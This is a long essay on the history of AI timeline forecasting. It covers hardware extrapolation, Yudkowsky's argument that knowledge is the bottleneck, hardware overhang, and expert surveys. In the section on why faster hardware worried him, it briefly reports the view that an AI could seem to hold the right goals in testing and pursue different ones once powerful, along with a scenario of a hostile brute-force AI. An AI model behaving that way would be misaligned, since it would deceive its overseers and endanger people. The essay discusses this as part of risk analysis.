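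Yudkowsky blamed the failures of AI on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence the way a single equation explains many physical phenomena. Researchers had repeatedly picked one property of the brain and expected everything else to follow from it. Promoters of early neural networks had boasted that their programs shared the brain's parallel architecture, and he replied that they could at most claim to share an earthworm's. The same complaint applies to processing speed. If a computer performs as many operations per second as a brain, it matches the brain in only that property, and someone still has to work out what program to run on it.

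Much of Yudkowsky's support for this view came from evolutionary psychology. He quoted Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of that field, who held that evolution has no special tendency to build organisms on simple and general principles. This is a good reason to think that brains are complicated, but a weaker one to think that engineers must design all the complexity themselves, because a simple learning procedure might produce it, as Bostrom had suggested for an artificial cortex. Yudkowsky later stopped regarding the theory as useful for building AI. The knowledge objection doesn't depend on it, though. Even if intelligence comes from a simple learning rule, someone still has to find the rule, and no one can predict when that will happen from the price of computers.

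### Trading hardware against understanding

In a 2006 draft of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky wrote that people tend to think large computers are what will make AI possible. He called this assumption "extremely questionable". He thought futurists outside the field talked about hardware because it is easy to measure, while progress in understanding intelligence was reported less because nobody could plot it on a neat chart. Bostrom's postscripts fit this description well, since they give speeds for each new supercomputer and hardly mention software.

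Yudkowsky proposed asking how much understanding AI requires at a minimum, instead of how much hardware, the usual question among forecasters. He proposed treating the understanding required as something that falls as hardware improves. Natural selection is the extreme case, because it produced human intelligence through a vast amount of trial and error, with no understanding. Scanning a human brain neuron by neuron and running the copy on a computer, which he discussed elsewhere in the chapter, would require an intermediate amount of understanding.

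| Way to produce a human-level mind | Understanding needed | Computing power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat natural selection | almost none | a vast amount |
| Copy a brain neuron by neuron | how to scan and simulate neurons | considerably more than the brain itself has |
| Design an AI | how intelligence works | much less than copying a brain |

Copying a brain takes more computing power than the brain has because the simulation must reproduce every accident of biology that affects how neurons process information. Yudkowsky therefore expected that by the time anyone could copy a brain, hardware and cognitive science would be more than good enough to build an AI by other means. He compared building an AI by copying a brain to making a jumbo jet by enlarging a bird.

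This framing improves on Moravec's, which relied on a single estimate of the brain's computing power, and critics disputed its size. Yudkowsky replaced that number with a curve on which brain-equivalent compute has no special place. The brain shows how much computing evolution ended up using, but engineers might need less with better ideas or far more with worse ones.

Yudkowsky had little evidence for how the curve slopes. Humans have about three times as much brain as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead. He took this to suggest that software matters more than hardware, and also that small increases in hardware can support large improvements in software. But human brains differ from chimpanzee brains in organisation as well as size, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of software and hardware, and a reader could just as easily conclude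 that tripling the hardware was what mattered. Yudkowsky offered it only as one more point to consider. He also doubted that a thousand times the hardware would produce anything like a thousand times the intelligence, but admitted that his doubt was unreliable because nobody could do the calculation.

By the end of the decade, this objection was the public position of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), he, Shulman and colleagues wrote that the institute did not know when AIs would begin to improve themselves rapidly, and suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem" that would require new insight.

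### Two lines that cross

Yudkowsky gave the clearest version of the argument in his 2021 dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It opens with him debating Moravec in 1988, when he was eight years old. He explains there that the conversation is invented and that his character reasons as he did in 2021, so the scene is evidence only of how he later made the argument.

In the dialogue he makes the date of AGI depend on three factors:

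- the computing power available in each year, which forecasters can chart;
- the state of knowledge about cognition and algorithms in each year, which is much harder to measure;
- the computing power that AGI would require at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing.

Together, the state of knowledge and the requirement at each level of knowledge determine how much computing power AGI would take in a given year. That amount falls as people learn more, while the available amount rises. AGI becomes possible when the falling line meets the rising one. If both lines are straight on a logarithmic scale, the wait is easy to calculate:

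years to wait = (required − available) ÷ (yearly growth in available + yearly fall in required)

All four quantities are in orders of magnitude. Suppose the best computers of 2005 run at 10^14 operations per second, a little below the real speed of IBM's Blue Gene/L that year. Suppose also that their speed grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which means doubling every 18 months. Two forecasters accept these figures but disagree about how much computing power AGI would take.

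| | Lower requirement | Higher requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Available in 2005 | 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Yearly growth in available power | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Required with the knowledge of 2005 | 10^20 | 10^26 |
| Yearly fall in the requirement | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Wait | 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 years | 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48 years |
| Lines cross in | 2025, at 10^18 | 2053, at about 10^23.6 |

The forecasters agree on every fact about computers, but their dates are 28 years apart because they disagree about how much computing power AGI requires. Since this is their only disagreement, further work on Moore's law or the retina would not bring the dates together. A forecaster who uses Moravec's figure for the brain as the requirement gets a constant 10^14, which computing power reaches immediately, in 2005.

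Knowledge also doesn't have to advance smoothly. Suppose the lower requirement has fallen to 10^19.5 by 2010 and someone then has an idea that cuts it by five orders of magnitude, to 10^14.5. The best computers already run at 10^15, so AGI becomes possible fifteen years ahead of schedule without any change in the hardware trend. The knowledge objection therefore doesn't support the view that AGI is far away, because it makes early dates as hard to exclude as late ones.

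Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in December 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Fermi had calculated in advance that the pile would be able to sustain a chain reaction somewhere between layers 56 and 57, and he was right. Yudkowsky told the story to show how suddenly a steadily growing pile can cross a threshold, but it also shows what a forecaster would need. Fermi could predict the layer because he could calculate how many further fissions each fission would cause. Hardware forecasters could measure the growth of computing power, but they had no comparable theory for calculating how much AGI would require.

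### What a hardware curve can still tell

In Yudkowsky's invented scene, Moravec defends his estimate of the brain's computing power with an argument Kurzweil had used for his own estimate, that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the forecast date by only "7 years or so". Yudkowsky's character replies that the brain's computing power is the wrong quantity to estimate, so estimating it carefully is useless.

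His answer is a good objection to Moravec's particular date, but it does not show that hardware is uninformative. In the example, each extra order of magnitude in the requirement delays AGI by 3.3 years if the gap closes at 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, and by four years if it closes at 0.25. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the requirement by a factor of a million and wrong about the date by only two or three decades, though that is still a large error for someone planning a research career.

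If computers had stopped improving in 2005 and knowledge had advanced at the same rates, the lower requirement would have fallen to the available level in 2065 instead of 2025, and the higher one in 2245 instead of 2053. Someone who knew only that computers would keep improving would therefore have had good reason to expect AGI much earlier than someone who thought they would stop.

Yudkowsky's own framing implies that natural selection even gives a rough upper limit on the date of AGI. Moravec's ceiling of 10^18 trials, at one second each on a computer running at 10^14 operations per second, comes to 10^32 operations. A machine that could finish them in a year would need about 3 × 10^24 operations per second, which the trend in the example reaches around 2057. If each trial had to last as long as a twenty-year childhood, the date would be about 2100. These figures leave out the computation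 needed to simulate a world for the candidates, and they assume that hardware keeps improving at the same pace for 50 to 100 years. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky declined to guess how long Moore's law would last, called it "a red herring" and said that nobody could use it to forecast the arrival of AI. That is right if a forecast means naming a year, but a rising supply of hardware still sets a loose limit on how long ignorance can delay AGI.

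Kurzweil tried to supply the missing line. In Edge's *One Half an Argument* he agreed that sufficient hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", and he estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years, while the computing power that a fixed sum buys doubled every year. His evidence was that teams of three or four people now did in a few months work that had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. That is roughly a fifteenfold gain, or four doublings in 25 years, which matches his estimate. A doubling every six years is also 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, the slower rate in the example. But Kurzweil measured how quickly programmers write kinds of software they already know how to write. His figure can't supply the missing line because it doesn't measure how much computing power an AGI program would need, or how quickly that amount was falling.

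Whether anyone could draw this line depends on what the missing knowledge is like. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts from late 2008 in which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Hanson used the example of Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

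The two men were arguing about what happens once AIs exist, but their disagreement also matters for predicting when AIs will arrive. If knowledge comes as thousands of small insights, the requirement should fall fairly steadily, and a forecaster could measure the fall and extrapolate it as Moravec extrapolated his price curve. If it comes as a few large insights, the requirement drops in steps whose timing nobody can predict. In 2008 no one had the measurements to tell which was true.

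Better hardware may also help researchers produce the missing knowledge. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a later critique, argues this from the history of video games. Every few years a new machine arrived with several times the power of the last, and programmers soon found new algorithms that made good use of it. They had long since exhausted the old Atari consoles, and no clever algorithm would make a modern game engine run on one. If AI research works the same way, a hardware chart is evidence about progress in knowledge as well as hardware. The analogy is imperfect because game programmers knew what they wanted on the screen and could see at once whether a program produced it. Nobody in 2006 could specify an AGI program that clearly.

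Yudkowsky did not think that faster computers sped up research very much, at least in chip design. He imagined limiting Intel's engineers to computers from 1998, or giving them sealed computers from 2018, and guessed that the doubling time of Moore's law would change from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. A reader objected that engineers could not even simulate a modern chip on 1998 machines. Yudkowsky replied that they could link many old machines together at a cost Intel would hardly notice. He acknowledged that he did not work at Intel and was open to correction. Even if he was right about chips, the result would not carry over easily to AI. Moravec had described a robot that needed five hours to cross 30 metres, and a researcher working with such a robot learns much more each week from a faster computer.

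### The question to Kurzweil

Yudkowsky also disagreed with Kurzweil about what would happen to the curve once AGI existed. In 2001 Kurzweil calculated that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 operations per second, his figure for one human brain, in 2023, and ten billion times as much by 2049. That is 33 doublings in 26 years, or one every nine to ten months, all after the machines have matched the brain.

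In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky recalled questioning Kurzweil at a talk in about 2004. He suggested that Moore's law would keep making human-equivalent AIs faster even if they never became more intelligent. Once they thought thousands of times faster than people, they could do thousands of years of work on new computing technology in a few calendar years. He asked whether progress would then depart from the Moore's law graph. Kurzweil answered that faster research by AIs was exactly what would keep Moore's law on track. Yudkowsky thanked him but privately thought Kurzweil had mistaken the graph for the cause. In Yudkowsky's view, Moore's law was a product of human minds working at human speed, so nobody should expect it to continue unchanged once different minds did the work.

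Only Yudkowsky's account of the exchange is available. He wrote it about seventeen years later and put a question mark beside the date. Kurzweil's answer has some merit. If each doubling is harder than the last, human engineers might eventually fail to keep up, and AIs could supply the extra effort. But the curve would continue at the same pace only if the difficulty rose almost exactly as fast as the AIs' speed. At a thousand times human speed, AIs would do ten months of thinking in about seven hours. They might still have to wait for factories and experiments, which could slow them down a great deal, but there is no reason to expect those delays to reproduce the old trend.

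In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky returned to the runaway doublings of his 1996 essay and put them into an equation. He let y stand for the total time that researchers have spent thinking, and assumed that computer speed s grows exponentially with it, so that s = e^y. Human researchers do one year of thinking in each calendar year, which gives the ordinary Moore's law, s = e^t. He then supposed that the researchers are human minds running on the chips they design. They think s times as fast, so the equation becomes

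dy/dt = e^y, with the solution y = −ln(C − t)

The solution reaches infinity at time C, which is about 2.2 years away if speed doubles after every 18 months of thinking. If chip-making stalled for ten years of the researchers' own time once their computers were running 64 times faster than at the start, people outside would see a pause of about eight weeks.

Yudkowsky said that this model, like the earlier version, was not realistic. He meant only to show how differently a trend behaves when its product feeds back into its cause. Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and complained that it left out what even the simplest standard growth models include. His criticism limits what anyone can conclude about how fast the change would be, but it doesn't support the assumption that nothing would change.

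In his 2007 essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, Yudkowsky placed this dispute among three ideas that people called the singularity. Kurzweil's school expected technology to accelerate along curves smooth enough to predict the date of AI. Vinge's school held that nobody can predict what happens once minds more intelligent than ours begin to shape the future. The third school went back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "intelligence explosion" in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. Yudkowsky thought that moderate versions of these ideas supported one another but that the strong versions conflicted. For example, extending today's Moore's law past AGI to describe the end of the century contradicts both Vinge and Good.

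This objection applies only to the period after AGI. If Yudkowsky was right, Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the singularity has no good basis, because he reached it by extending the price curve through years in which machines would be doing the research. His date of 2029 for human-level AI comes before that period, so only the objection about missing knowledge applies to it.

### Why faster hardware worried him

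In 1999 Yudkowsky thought it worth trying to run a brute-force AI on the immensely powerful computers that nanotechnology might provide. His 2006 chapter described almost the same event as a catastrophe. In the chapter's imagined scenario, a well-meaning group of governments develops nanotechnology and prevents all accidents and weapons. But powerful computers become widely available, someone uses them to build an AI by brute force, and the AI turns out to be hostile to human life.

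He changed his mind because of the problem of how to build a powerful AI whose goals are good for people, which he called Friendly AI. He thought it acceptable to fail at both AI and Friendly AI, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. Faster hardware makes it easier to succeed at AI alone, because it lets people combine techniques they do not understand until something works. He saw "no obvious reason" why it would also help them give the result the right goals.

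Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story that he warned might be apocryphal. The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it, it did no better than chance. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A faster computer would not have prevented this mistake. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could likewise seem to have the right goals during testing and pursue different ones when it became powerful.

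Yudkowsky summed up the worry in a joke he called "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to wreck the planet falls by one point every 18 months. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he used it to restate the knowledge objection. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster, because nobody knows the current minimum. If disaster comes once the minimum falls to 130, a current minimum of 140 would leave 15 years, and a current minimum of 170 would leave 60.

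This fear depends on hardware mattering a great deal. If AGI were impossible without deep understanding, Moore's law would be harmless, since people who understood minds well enough to build one would have a fair chance of building it safely. Yudkowsky thought every technology that increased computing power did net harm because he believed brute force could substitute for understanding. When he called Moore's law a red herring, he must have meant only that it couldn't be used to predict the year AGI would arrive. Bostrom later accepted the same argument. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he thought better hardware would probably be bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner and make brute-force methods more likely.

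Yudkowsky thought the lack of a date was no reason to wait. Past technological revolutions had usually come with little warning, and he expected the foundations of Friendly AI to take years to build. He saw little use in restricting supercomputers in the meantime because, he wrote, yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop. He also expected AI researchers to fight any such rule, and he doubted its benefit. He thought the raw materials for AI were already everywhere, even in wristwatches and dishwashers, so only missing knowledge separated the world from danger. He compared this to a world where uranium had powered cars and ships for years before anyone thought of a chain reaction.

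The rest of his argument does not fully support that comparison. An ideal program might run on the computers of 2006, but his own account implies that builders with poor understanding need much larger machines. If such builders were likely to reach AGI first, as he feared, the largest computers would be the ones to watch, and limiting them might allow more time for the work he wanted done.

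## 2008–2016: forecasting without a single hardware date

Safety researchers who rejected hardware-based dates for AGI still needed some view of when it might come, because a plan for the next ten years differs greatly from a plan for the next hundred. Those at the Singularity Institute kept computing power as one uncertain quantity among several. In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented The Uncertain Future, a web application that turned a visitor's beliefs into a probability of AGI for each year up to 2070. They complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story, and that Kurzweil had given dates without probabilities. They also warned that simple trend extrapolation could "very easily break" when circumstances changed.

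### How The Uncertain Future combined its inputs

The application distinguished two ways of building human-level AI. "Neuromorphic" AI copies features of the brain into software, and its programmers need not understand in detail why the copy works. The alternative is a program that engineers design from a theory of intelligence. Computing power entered only the calculation for brain-like AI, which *A5 Math*, a page of the application's documentation, gives as a product:

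P(brain-like AI in a given year) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough knowledge of the brain)

The user stated the probability that AI is possible at all, and this stayed the same for every year. For knowledge of the brain, the user chose a log-normal distribution over dates, a hump with a long tail towards late years. The hardware term was the probability that

computing power per dollar × money of the best-funded project > computing power required

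The user entered ranges for the money and the requirement, and a rough year for the end of Moore's law. In the model, computing power per dollar grew exponentially and then levelled off around that year.

Moravec's calculation has the same hardware parts, but he chose a single figure for each, while the application used ranges. The application also added a term for knowledge of the brain, which often decides the result. Suppose a user thinks that by 2040 the three probabilities are 90%, 80% and 30%, which multiply to about 22%. Making the hardware (80%) certain would raise the product only to 27%, while making knowledge of the brain (30%) certain would raise it to 72%.

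Users stated directly how likely AI designed from a theory was by various years, rather than having the application calculate it. The designers had therefore accepted the knowledge objection without finding a way to measure the missing knowledge. According to *How your answers were used to produce the timeline above*, the application then combined the two routes as independent possibilities. If brain-like AI has a probability of 22% and designed AI 20%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.78 × 0.80, or about 38%. The Uncertain Future's *Visualizing "The Future According to You"* lists further questions about catastrophes that might interrupt research and methods of boosting human brains that might speed it up.

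The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges as a flaw that the model treats the hardware required and the knowledge required as independent, although one discovery could change both. For example, engineers would need less computing power and less neuroscience if a coarse copy of the brain were good enough than if they had to copy every neuron.

Suppose, for example, that AI is certainly possible, and that a coarse copy and a detailed copy are equally likely to be necessary.

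| | Coarse copy is enough | Detailed copy is necessary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough hardware by 2040 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Enough knowledge by 2040 | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Both | 55% | 3% | 29% |

The application multiplied the two averages, which gives 24% instead of 29%. The error grows for early dates, when only the easy case could succeed, so the model made early AGI look less likely than the user's beliefs implied.

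Two people could use The Uncertain Future to find which of their beliefs caused them to disagree about the date of AGI, but not to learn when the knowledge needed to build it would arrive.

### Why a late AGI might arrive suddenly

In October 2010 Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg, who had questioned Moravec's brain estimate twelve years earlier, asked what follows if software is the bottleneck. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, started from an argument they found in Moravec, Vinge and the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. According to this argument, computers more powerful than a brain will become cheap within several decades, and researchers will probably write the software within two decades after that, so human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

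The premise about software is the weak one. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a summary published the day after their talk, Sandberg (2010) reported that better hardware had allowed "some amazing improvements" in chess, text processing and computer vision, but that better software often produced larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware had improved a billionfold and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, yet AI had made no comparable leap. Sandberg suspected that researchers must make certain discoveries one after another. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand people working for ten, because some experiments cannot start until others have finished.

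Shulman and Sandberg then worked out how each answer changes what happens when AGI arrives:

1. The amount of thinking that AI can do depends on the available hardware, because a faster computer can run a program faster, run more copies of it or perhaps run a larger version.
2. If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers build the first AGI as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. They have little computing power left for extra copies, so further growth has to wait for more hardware.
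3. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving after it has passed the level that AGI needs. When someone finally finds the program, far more computing power exists than one copy requires.

Sandberg called the surplus in the last case a "hardware overhang". Its size is easy to calculate if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the AGI program needs a fixed amount.

| Years between sufficient hardware and working software | Copies that the same money can run at once |
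|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 16 |
| 15 | about 1,000 |
| 30 | about 1,000,000 |

On this argument, an early AGI should lead to fairly gradual change, while a late one should lead to sudden change. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently that AGI would arrive late and still bring gradual change. Someone who expected the software to take a long time therefore had more reason to worry about hardware. A late breakthrough would follow years of disappointing results, so governments would probably be unprepared, and whoever made it would have a strong incentive to exploit their lead and compromise on safety.

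Other writers at the institute used the same reasoning. Salamon (2011) listed it among the reasons to expect a rapid transition after the first human-level AI. In their 2010 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of a "glut of hardware" that could run many copies of an AI at high speed.

Shulman and Sandberg reached this conclusion by assuming that extra hardware does little to help researchers find the software. Yudkowsky, however, feared that people with enough computing power could build AGI without much of the understanding it would otherwise require. If he was right, somebody would use the surplus hardware to find AGI by brute force before the surplus grew to a millionfold. Faster hardware is dangerous on either view. If it cannot replace insight, it makes the arrival of AGI more sudden, and if it can, AGI comes earlier and with less understanding.

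They also compared the available hardware with the compute needed to run the finished program. Moravec had expected factories to train robot minds on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own. A project that needed such a machine to produce the first AGI could run a thousand copies as soon as it finished, even if hardware had been the bottleneck all along. The arrival of an early AGI might therefore be less gradual than Sandberg's title suggests.

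Sandberg had few remedies. He mentioned institutions that would prepare for an unexpected breakthrough, and even deliberately slowing Moore's law, but asked who would want to slow it. He also considered speeding up the development of brain emulation, the scanning and simulation of a human brain, so that machine intelligence would arrive before the surplus became large. He acknowledged this could fail for the same reason if neuroscience turned out to be the bottleneck.

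### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Yudkowsky had treated natural selection as the route that needs the most computing power and the least understanding, but he gave no figure for the computing power. Shulman and Bostrom gave one in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012).

They counted the neurons that evolution had been working on. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time, and with up to a million neurons each they have about 10^25 neurons between them. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. To simulate that history in one year, a computer would have to run 10^9 times faster than life:

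10^25 neurons × 10^9 × operations per second for each neuron

A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, which gives 10^37 FLOP/s. A highly detailed model could take 10^10, which gives 10^44. Shulman and Bostrom's full range was 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s, and the best supercomputers of 2012 managed about 10^16. If speeds grow tenfold every five years, a computer reaches 10^37 after 105 years. They concluded that engineers could not count on simply repeating evolution this century, but might save a great deal of computation by skipping whatever had nothing to do with intelligence, such as immune systems.

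Even this figure might be too low. Moravec had reasoned that if blind evolution could produce intelligence, competent engineers could too. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Suppose intelligence evolves on one suitable planet in a billion billion. Anyone who asks how hard it was must live on a planet where it happened, so they will always find a success in their history, however rare success is. If the odds were that low, one simulation of Earth's history would almost certainly fail to produce intelligence, and the computation needed would be a billion billion times greater.

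Shulman and Bostrom found a partial answer to the selection effect in the intelligence of crows and octopuses, which Moravec had also cited. People could have existed without either animal, so the selection effect does not explain the animals' intelligence. This suggests that evolution does not need extraordinary luck to get that far. Evolution has produced language and science only once, so it remains unclear how much luck that last step took. Shulman and Bostrom judged that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument moderately or not at all, depending on disputed questions about how observers should reason from their own existence.

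On these figures, we probably won't have enough computing power for a century to produce AGI by simulating natural selection with no understanding of intelligence. Any earlier AGI would have to rely at least partly on human understanding or on a search much more efficient than natural selection.

### Refusing to name a decade

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), the institute's main academic statement of these years, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law would continue or that hardware determines progress in software. They argued that AGI was likely enough this century to matter, and that many developments could hasten or delay it. They thought hardware extrapolation was more useful for brain emulation, because evolution has in effect already produced the program and the work might consist mostly of scaling up microscopes and simulations.

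In *When Will AI Be Created?*, Muehlhauser (2013) explained why the usual alternatives to a hardware date also disappointed him. Surveys of experts gave medians around the middle of the century, but most were conducted at conferences for enthusiasts. At one such conference in 2011, the 30 usable answers had medians of 2028 for a 10% chance of AGI, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The most representative survey dated from 1973, and its most common answer was "more than 50 years". That was correct, but someone who expected AGI in a thousand years would have given the same answer.

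Muehlhauser did not dismiss trends altogether. At the 1989 computer chess championship, an organiser asked 43 participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One correctly chose 1997, 13 chose earlier years, 28 chose later years and one answered "never". Eleven expected it in 2010 or later. Computer chess had improved steadily for two decades, and Kurzweil predicted the date to within about a year by extending that trend.

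The curve worked because it measured playing strength, and the champion's strength was a known point on the same scale. Muehlhauser concluded that a forecaster of AGI needs a measure that improves predictably and on which some level reliably implies AGI. Computing power per dollar improved predictably, but no amount of it implied AGI. Progress in software was closer to what he wanted to predict, but he knew of no general measure of it and thought it came in fits and starts. (He did cite cases in which better algorithms had contributed as much as faster processors, or more.)

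He ended with the deliberately modest claim that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. That leaves at least a 30% chance of AGI after 2043 and at least a 30% chance before 2113. Someone could accept this and still give AGI a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2043, so the claim mainly ruled out high confidence rather than particular dates. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the median answer, a 50% chance by 2040–2050, is consistent with his claim.

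By 2016 Muehlhauser had moved to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaking organisation. In a review of AI timelines, he still held that it is easier to forecast what machines will be able to do, such as how much computation they will provide for a given price, than how engineers will achieve it.

### What past predictions were worth

Muehlhauser's caution owed much to a study of how earlier forecasters had done. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions that Singularity Institute researchers had collected from literature going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and Armstrong and Sotala reduced each to a single median date. They then tested two popular jokes about the field. The data did not support the first, that forecasters always expect AI just in time to see it before they die. The second is that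 AI is always 15 to 25 years away, and this was indeed the most common prediction among both experts and non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala reported that expert predictions contradicted each other widely and looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, traced the finding about non-experts to an error in building and reading a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. AI Impacts later published an edited version of the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that specialists in AGI were more optimistic than other AI researchers, so expertise did make some difference, though it didn't necessarily make predictions more accurate. The median date by which forecasters thought AGI more likely than not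 was 2037.

The finding about 15 to 25 years held up better. In the edited data, predictions made before and after 2000 put AGI a similar number of years away, so forecasters kept moving the date later as time passed. That is embarrassing if they were measuring progress towards a fixed goal, but more defensible if they thought a breakthrough equally likely in any year, because they should then expect the same remaining wait after each year without one.

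Neither finding is much evidence about hardware extrapolation in particular. The 95 predictions mixed extrapolated trends with philosophical arguments and expert guesses, and Armstrong and Sotala called Moore's law "a highly successful non-causal model", meaning that it predicted well without explaining the causes. A date based on a steady hardware trend should also get closer as time passes. Moravec's earliest dates had receded, but from 1988 he kept to about 2030 or a little sooner for a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer. Kurzweil kept to 2029 for the Turing test, so these two forecasts did not keep receding like the dates in the joke.

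A predicted date can stay the same for years and still be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala argued from research on expert judgment that people predict well only when they get prompt feedback on their errors, which nobody forecasting AGI receives. Their argument applies fully to the lag between sufficient hardware and working software, which Moravec and Kurzweil had to guess, but much less to the hardware curve, because forecasters can check it against new prices every year.

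Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* offered a more direct test because it contained many predictions for particular years. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used the book as one of five case studies. Armstrong had asked volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 on a scale from true to false. A little over 40% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". Kurzweil had scored his own predictions for that year at 86%, so the result depends heavily on who judges them. Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

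The drop suggests that Kurzweil's method is less reliable over longer periods, but most of the statements were about products and habits. He expected, for example, that by 2009 people would dictate most text to a computer. Such a prediction can fail because people prefer keyboards, even if computers are as fast as he expected. The scores are therefore mainly evidence about his assumption that society quickly adopts whatever the hardware allows.

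Price data are better evidence about hardware. In 2015 AI Impacts estimated that computing power per dollar had grown about tenfold every four years over the previous 25 years. At that rate it grows a hundred-thousandfold in twenty years, whereas Kurzweil's doubling every year gives a millionfold gain. A hardware date that depended on his rate would have slipped by about four years over that period. That error is small compared with the uncertainty about software, which users of The Uncertain Future could spread over most of a century.

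### The researchers who kept hardware in front

Some people close to AI safety still thought computing power was the best available guide. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010. From about 2009, he published forecasts on his blog. He expected human-level AI around 2028, with 2025 as the most likely year. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Legg later said he had formed this view around 2001, partly from reading Kurzweil. He reasoned that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, so algorithms that could use them would become very valuable.

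A log-normal curve through Legg's three points gives a probability of more than 80% for AGI before 2043, which is more confidence than Muehlhauser thought anyone should have. Legg thought researchers already understood roughly what a learning agent had to do, so he was not claiming that hardware alone would produce AGI. In 2011 he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years that would learn basic vision, movement and language instead of having programmers specify them. This gave people an intermediate milestone to check long before 2028, which neither Moravec's price curve nor Muehlhauser's 70% rule provided.

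Jacob Cannell, a programmer who wrote on the rationalist forum LessWrong, challenged the premise of the knowledge objection. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), he argued that the cortex runs a general learning procedure and that experience, more than the genes, produces most adult abilities. Yudkowsky had described the mind in 2002 as many specialised parts, each needing its own design. If Cannell was right, engineers had to find one good learning procedure and give it enough computing power and experience. His evidence resembled the ferret evidence Bostrom used in 1997, but by 2015 artificial neural networks had begun to learn to see.

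Cannell also believed that the brain is close to the limits of physics. He put neurons about one order of magnitude above the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, while Yudkowsky thought the gap was more like six orders. The difference matters to anyone who uses the brain to estimate what AGI needs. If neurons are already nearly as efficient as physics allows, engineers cannot build conventional chips that do the same operations for a tiny fraction of the energy, and they would need a better algorithm to use much less energy than the brain. Sandberg looked into the question and thought there was a good deal of room to improve on nature, but he remained uncertain.

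Peter McCluskey, an investor who blogs about AI, made the fullest case for starting with hardware. His *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* appeared in December 2017, slightly later than the others' work. He noted that algorithms and hardware had improved at similar rates in several fields, and thought the most likely reason was that faster computers let researchers test more algorithms. He also suspected that the apparent pace of algorithmic progress was misleading, because people rarely study fields in which it has stopped. He cited the biological finding that intelligence across species rises with the logarithm of brain size. In his view, people run much the same general algorithms as other large primates and owe their advantage mainly to learning from one another.

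To work out a date, McCluskey then took published estimates of the brain's computing power, which ranged from 10^16 to 10^22 FLOP/s. Running that much compute would cost between $1,000 and $1 billion an hour at 2015 prices. He guessed that a large organisation would eventually pay between $100,000 and $1 million an hour for a human-level AI. With the highest compute estimate and the lowest budget, the price would have to fall by four orders of magnitude. If each tenfold fall took twelve years, brain-equivalent compute would become affordable by 2063. With middle values of 10^19 FLOP/s and $500,000 an hour, it was already affordable.

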